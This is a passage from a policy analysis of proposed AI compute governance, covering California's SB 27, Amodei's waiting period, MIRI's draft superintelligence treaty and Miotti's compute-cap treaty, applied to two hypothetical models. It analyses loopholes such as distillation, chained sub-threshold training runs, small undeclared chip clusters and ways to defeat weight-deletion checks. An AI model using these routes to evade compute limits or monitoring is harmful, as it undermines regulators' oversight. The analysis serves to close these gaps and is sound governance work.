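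The date of the last change should be easier to prove than training compute. A developer can calculate a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and give it to a regulator when the model goes into storage. If the file produces the same hash in 2027, its weights are the same as when it was stored. A file's date stamp is weak evidence because copying can change it and anyone can edit it. Model A's developer had no legal reason to give a regulator a hash in 2025, so it might have to rely on old backups and cloud logs.

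### The cap on research compute

The cap would limit the percentage of a very large developer's computing that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. A stored model uses no chips, so it cannot count toward the cap. Once the model is running, the computing it uses counts if the work is frontier AI research, regardless of the model's age.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to sort a company's computing that suggests where the lines might fall. If SB 27 followed it, the results for a restored Model A would be roughly these:

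| Use of Model A | Counts as capabilities research? |
|---|---|
| Answering customers | No, though the company would disclose separately any part that it later trains on |
| Safety work with little benefit to capabilities | No |
| Writing code for a more capable model's training | Yes |
| Generating training data for a more capable model | Yes |

In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent. Under a 20 percent cap, a developer with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 for research. Running a thousand copies of Model A as research agents would take 32,000 chips, nearly a third of that allowance. A newer model of equal ability would probably be smaller and need fewer chips. The cap therefore makes large, inefficient models less attractive for research, even though the waiting period makes old models more attractive.

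SB 27 counts operations, whereas Dean and Larsen count chip-hours. The bill lets each developer choose how to measure operations, which Lifland and colleagues consider open to gaming. Chips that generate text often run far below their maximum speed, so a count of operations actually performed would understate how much hardware those thousand copies occupy. Developers would have to publish their compute allocations, but the bill would not require independent verification until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

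### Support for the bill and the exemption below 10^25 FLOP

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 because they think it could slow AI development, "quite optimistically" by a year or so. The delay would allow more time for safety research and for federal and international measures. They expect the cap to have a strong effect immediately, and the waiting period to matter more once AI systems do most of the research. They also fear that the bill would come too late. One of them gives May 2027 as his median date for AI that can fully automate AI research, and the others give dates later that year.

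Their main criticism is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could do its research with smaller models. They think a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would remain available under a waiting period of several months.

On the nine-month trend used for Model A, that looks doubtful. Six months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6, so a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would only match a six-month-old model trained with 1.6×10^25. For such a model to match the finished Model B in December 2027, the compute needed would have to fall elevenfold in six months, halving about every seven and a half weeks. Recent progress may be faster than the nine-month estimate, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to be much faster to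 reach that rate.

Distillation offers a quicker route. Model B's developer could train a small student model on Model B's output during the wait. The bill would bar the developer from using that output to improve the training of frontier AI, but a student below 10^25 FLOP might not count as frontier AI. If it doesn't, the developer could lawfully train the student and use it for research immediately.

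Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would place little burden on the owners of old models, because a small model that has been stored for long enough has already completed the waiting period.

The spending test has a similar weakness. According to Lifland and colleagues, it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could avoid the cap by moving its research to smaller models.

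### Objections

Mowshowitz endorsed SB 27 the day after its introduction but expects "some very good objections to its key provisions". He reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, has mixed feelings about the bill because of caps set as a fraction of compute, but supports other provisions. Mowshowitz also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture that would favour the leading companies. He replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on those companies.

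He would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He now thinks the urgency justifies the risk. That worry is still reasonable while the bill's main numbers are blank, because the law would be very different with a two-week wait than with a two-year one.

A broader objection is that slowing down could let other countries take the lead. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely, and he proposes his own waiting period.

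### Amodei's version of the waiting period

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in which he applies this wait to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". His test is whether the model is much more capable, rather than whether its weights have changed, as in SB 27.

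A restored Model A would almost certainly not have to wait under Amodei's version, even after light fine-tuning, because a model from 2024 is unlikely to be significantly more capable than the others available in 2027. Compressed copies and most safety repairs would not have to wait for the same reason. The finished Model B is harder to classify, because someone would have to decide which models to compare it with and how large an improvement is significant. If it counted as significantly more capable, and the wait ran from the end of training in mid-June, its developer could start using it for research sometime between mid-August and mid-September 2027. Under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, research use could start at the end of June.

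Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimates are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, as it would under a literal reading of SB 27. If developers could use small improvements immediately, as Amodei's wording seems to allow, the delay would probably be shorter.

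## A draft treaty: limits on further training of existing models

Under California's SB 27, a developer could use an old model freely for research as long as nobody had recently changed its weights. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also treats running an old model differently from changing it, but its limit on changes is much stricter and would apply worldwide.

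*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades. People could keep running existing models, whatever their training compute, but could do only a small amount of further training on them.

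No government has adopted the draft, and its authors concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

### What the draft bans and allows

The limits depend on the size of a training run and on whether the model is new.

| Size of the run | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
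| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The last column covers all post-training, including post-training of new models. Under the draft, any training of a model created before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training, regardless of the run's size or data. This avoids a problem in the EU guidelines, which do not specify when later training becomes a new pre-training run.

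A developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute for any run that needs approval. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the facility. The coalition's technical body could change the thresholds and make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to a veto by either country.

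The separate limit for existing models is a compromise. The authors count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The authors conclude that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications to them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using older models above 10^24 FLOP.

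The thresholds are low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI also expected training methods to improve during the one or two years before an agreement could start, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable by then.

The limit for existing models is far tighter than any EU or California rule on further training. For Model A, the limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 0.1 percent of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1 percent, ten times the limit. Under the EU guidelines, another company becomes a provider only if its further training uses about 33 percent of the original compute.

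But a little further training can still matter, since the California committee estimates that fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. A run of 10^23 FLOP would train Model A on about 17 billion tokens, and even a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, would cover 1.7 billion. Someone could probably remove Model A's safeguards without reporting anything. The limit mainly prevents the long further training that could make an old model much more capable in general.

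### Whether successive runs add up

The draft bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP and defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". It has no clause that adds together the compute used in successive post-training runs. Article IV of the version of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also sets its limits per run.

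Read literally, this would let a developer train Model A eleven times with 9×10^22 FLOP each time. The total of 9.9×10^23 FLOP would be nearly ten times the limit, although no single run would exceed it.

The coalition could reply that a planned series of runs is one "process". The paper also describes the restriction elsewhere as one on total training FLOP, which suggests that it was not meant to allow such a series. In practice, inspectors would have to approve each of the eleven runs and could refuse once they saw the pattern. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are harder to control because nobody has to report them, and a hundred runs of 9×10^21 FLOP would total 9×10^23.

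A cumulative count of all training since the agreement began would settle the legal question. This would work well for Model A, which has one owner, but the count would be hard to keep for a model with published weights. Different people could each train a copy further and pass it on, and the file would not show how much training it had received.

Distillation is another way around the lower limit. If a developer trains a new model on Model A's output, the new model's first training run falls under the 10^24 limit, not the 10^23 limit. The draft does not add Model A's own training compute to the total, though the repealed US export rule did in some cases. However, inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse to approve the run.

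### Why inspectors would monitor chips

The draft relies on controlling hardware and does not require anyone to declare, register or delete stored weights. MIRI's *Summary* says that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that AI chips come from a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. An archive of weights costs almost nothing to keep and contains no AI chips, so inspectors would have no reason to visit it.

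Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the operator's declared work to check that the declaration was true. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training usually needs much faster connections than running a model does, so a facility with slow connections could serve Model A to customers but not easily train it. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

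Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because of how long an illegal training run would take on a cluster of that size. They assume 8-bit calculations at half the chips' maximum speed, which is about 1.6×10^16 operations a second for the cluster. They give the times for 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the other two times follow from the same speed.

| Amount of training | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|
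| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, the limit for existing models | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit for new models | 2 years |
| 5×10^25 FLOP, Model B's second round | 100 years |

The authors call the two-year run somewhat impractical, and MIRI adds that such a run would be unprecedented and might be detected. But a 73-day run is quite practical. An owner with 16 undeclared chips could put 2×10^23 FLOP, twice the legal limit, into an old model in under five months. The chip rule is therefore better at preventing large new models than at enforcing the limit on existing ones, though it would still make Model B's second round impossible on one small cluster.

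The chip limit also affects who can run a stored model without monitoring. Model A needs at least 25 H100 chips, so the cluster running it would have to be in a declared facility. If the owner compressed each weight from 2 bytes to 1, the model would fit on 13 chips, which is below the limit. Model B has half as many weights, so it fits on 13 chips without compression.

MIRI tightened the definition in 2026 to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains that the draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 chip is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the uncompressed Model A. The new definition covers such a cluster, which the original did not.

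Small clusters would also be the hardest to find. The draft gives governments 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility, but the authors' timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Model A needs 32 chips in practice, which is within that range.

### If an existing model is already dangerous to run

The plan depends on existing models being safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues concede that if running a model could cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. The same would apply to a model that could automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient training methods and make the compute limits ineffective.

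The authors wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of this as of August 2025. That assessment is out of date. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the analysts who assessed SB 27 expect AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive during 2027. If a company had such a model in storage when the treaty took effect, the draft would not stop the company from running it. If the technical body could not rule out banned research at a facility, it could order the facility to switch off its chips, but the draft has no procedure for withdrawing a particular model.

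*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers what governments would have to do if a dangerous model already existed. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, and either detect dangerous uses or verify that chips ran only approved models.

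Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless now. The draft treaty allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on any existing model. This is safe only if that much training could not make any of the stored models dangerous, and nobody has tested all of them for this.

The draft provides for tests only of models that come from declared training or post-training, so Model A could return from storage unchanged without being tested. The drafters could fix this by requiring tests before a developer restores a pre-agreement model. The tests would need repeating because, as the paper notes, a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better.

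### What it would take to declare or delete weights

A treaty could also require governments to declare every stored model above a threshold. The declaration would be simple, giving the model's size, the location of each copy and a hash of the file, but it would be hard to show that the list was complete.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses the related problem of monitoring every running copy of a model. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This works best if it starts before anyone can copy the weights. Model A was in commercial use for most of 2025, so an inspector who arrived in 2027 would have to rely on the developer's account of where the weights had been.

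The paper also discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only approved code. These could show that the model a country submits for testing is the same one it uses. The paper warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government. Even with perfectly secure chips, a match would identify only the copy given to the inspector and would not show whether others existed.

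*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on the models, data and code used in large-scale AI work. Its scope includes a rule on 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of the data, because someone could break the stricter rule with little compute. A ban on undeclared copies would be even harder to verify, since someone can break it without using any AI chips.

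Showing that one device no longer holds a file is easier. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a method in which an inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. The device can return all of it only by overwriting its previous contents. If Model A were on a 2-terabyte drive, the data would take about 27 minutes to transfer each way over a 10-gigabit connection.

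The device could keep the weights and still pass the test by sending the random data to another machine. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based method up to 2019 assumed that the device had no outside help during the test. Later work has tried to remove that assumption, but even a perfect test would cover only one device.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". A government could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it. Training normally puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Tamper-proof records might not reveal every copy, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

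The best available evidence might come from people, through interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Scher and Thiergart expect to work for a wide range of claims. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. As the draft is written, though, an engineer who reported a secret archive would achieve less than one who reported a secret training run, because keeping an archive would not violate the treaty.

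The rules on leaving the treaty have the same gap. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but it does not have to hand over or delete any models. It could keep Model A on a hard drive, though it would have few chips to run it on.

### Comparisons with ships and warheads

Scher and colleagues cite older arms treaties to show that countries have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships, which it listed by name. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, so each had to phase out more than 4,000.

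These examples support the idea of a low limit, but they are a poor guide to controlling stored models. A battleship is in one place, takes years to build and is hard to hide. Inspectors who watch it being dismantled can be sure the navy has one fewer ship. Deleting a copy of Model A proves much less, because the owner could easily have made another copy first.

Nuclear warheads are easier to hide than ships, but START also limited each country to a combined 1,600 of the missiles and bombers that carried them, which are easier to count. Chips have a similar role in the draft treaty because a model can't be used without hardware to run it. The comparison is weaker for a model that can run on only 13 chips.

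The closest precedent for the draft's treatment of old models is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which is also on the authors' list. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads, but did not require either side to give up the warheads it had. The draft likewise limits what developers can make next but lets owners keep their existing models.

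The authors cite precedents only to show that countries have accepted similar measures, not to prove that their plan would work. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, makes the same point and warns against presenting the proposal as normal.

### Miotti's ban on possession

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have applied directly to stored weights. It sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's limit for new models, but would require countries to ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it. It makes no exception for older models, so keeping Model A in an archive would be illegal even if nobody ran it.

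A ban on possessing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would deal with a stored model that is already dangerous, which MIRI's draft does not. It would also give governments a legal basis for removing open models from download sites and punishing people who sell copies. But everyone who had already downloaded one of these models would be breaking the law, and governments could not find all the copies. Miotti's treaty would require countries to report large concentrations of advanced chips, but not weights, and it has no procedure for verifying deletion. A country that secretly kept its best models would have an advantage over one that deleted them.

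More old models could become illegal over time. Miotti expects countries to lower the limit as training methods improve, and his treaty requires a review at least once a year. A model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP would be legal to keep at first, although its development and use would be regulated. If countries later lowered the limit to 10^23 FLOP, the owner would have to delete the model.

### Model A and Model B from January 2027

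Suppose that either treaty takes effect on 1 January 2027 in the country where both models are stored. The results would be:

| Action | MIRI's draft | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping either model in storage | Allowed, with no declaration | Banned |
| Restoring Model A unchanged in March | Allowed, with monitoring of the chips | Banned |
| Fine-tuning Model A with 10^24 FLOP | Banned, at ten times the limit | Banned |
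| Releasing Model B's original version | Allowed | Banned |
| Training Model B with a further 5×10^25 FLOP | Banned, at 500 times the limit | Banned |

Under MIRI's draft, Model A's developer could restore the model in March as planned. The 120-day period for moving chips into declared facilities would end on 1 May, so the model might run for several weeks before monitoring began.

Model B also counts as an existing model, even though nobody outside the company has used it, because the draft goes by when a developer created a model. The EU's rule for legacy models goes by when the developer first released it. Under the draft, Model B's developer could therefore release the original version at any time. The developer could also add up to 10^23 FLOP of training in one run, about 0.2 percent of the original training compute, but the planned second round of training would be illegal unless the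 coalition granted an exception.

The developer could avoid this by training earlier. If it finished the second round in December 2026, the result would be an existing model with 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which it could keep and run indefinitely. On 20,000 chips, the round would have to start by mid-October. Any company that expected the treaty would have the same incentive to train early, and it would have plenty of time because treaties usually take years to negotiate. An earlier cut-off, such as the date negotiations began, would reduce this incentive, but governments would then need evidence of when each stored model was trained.
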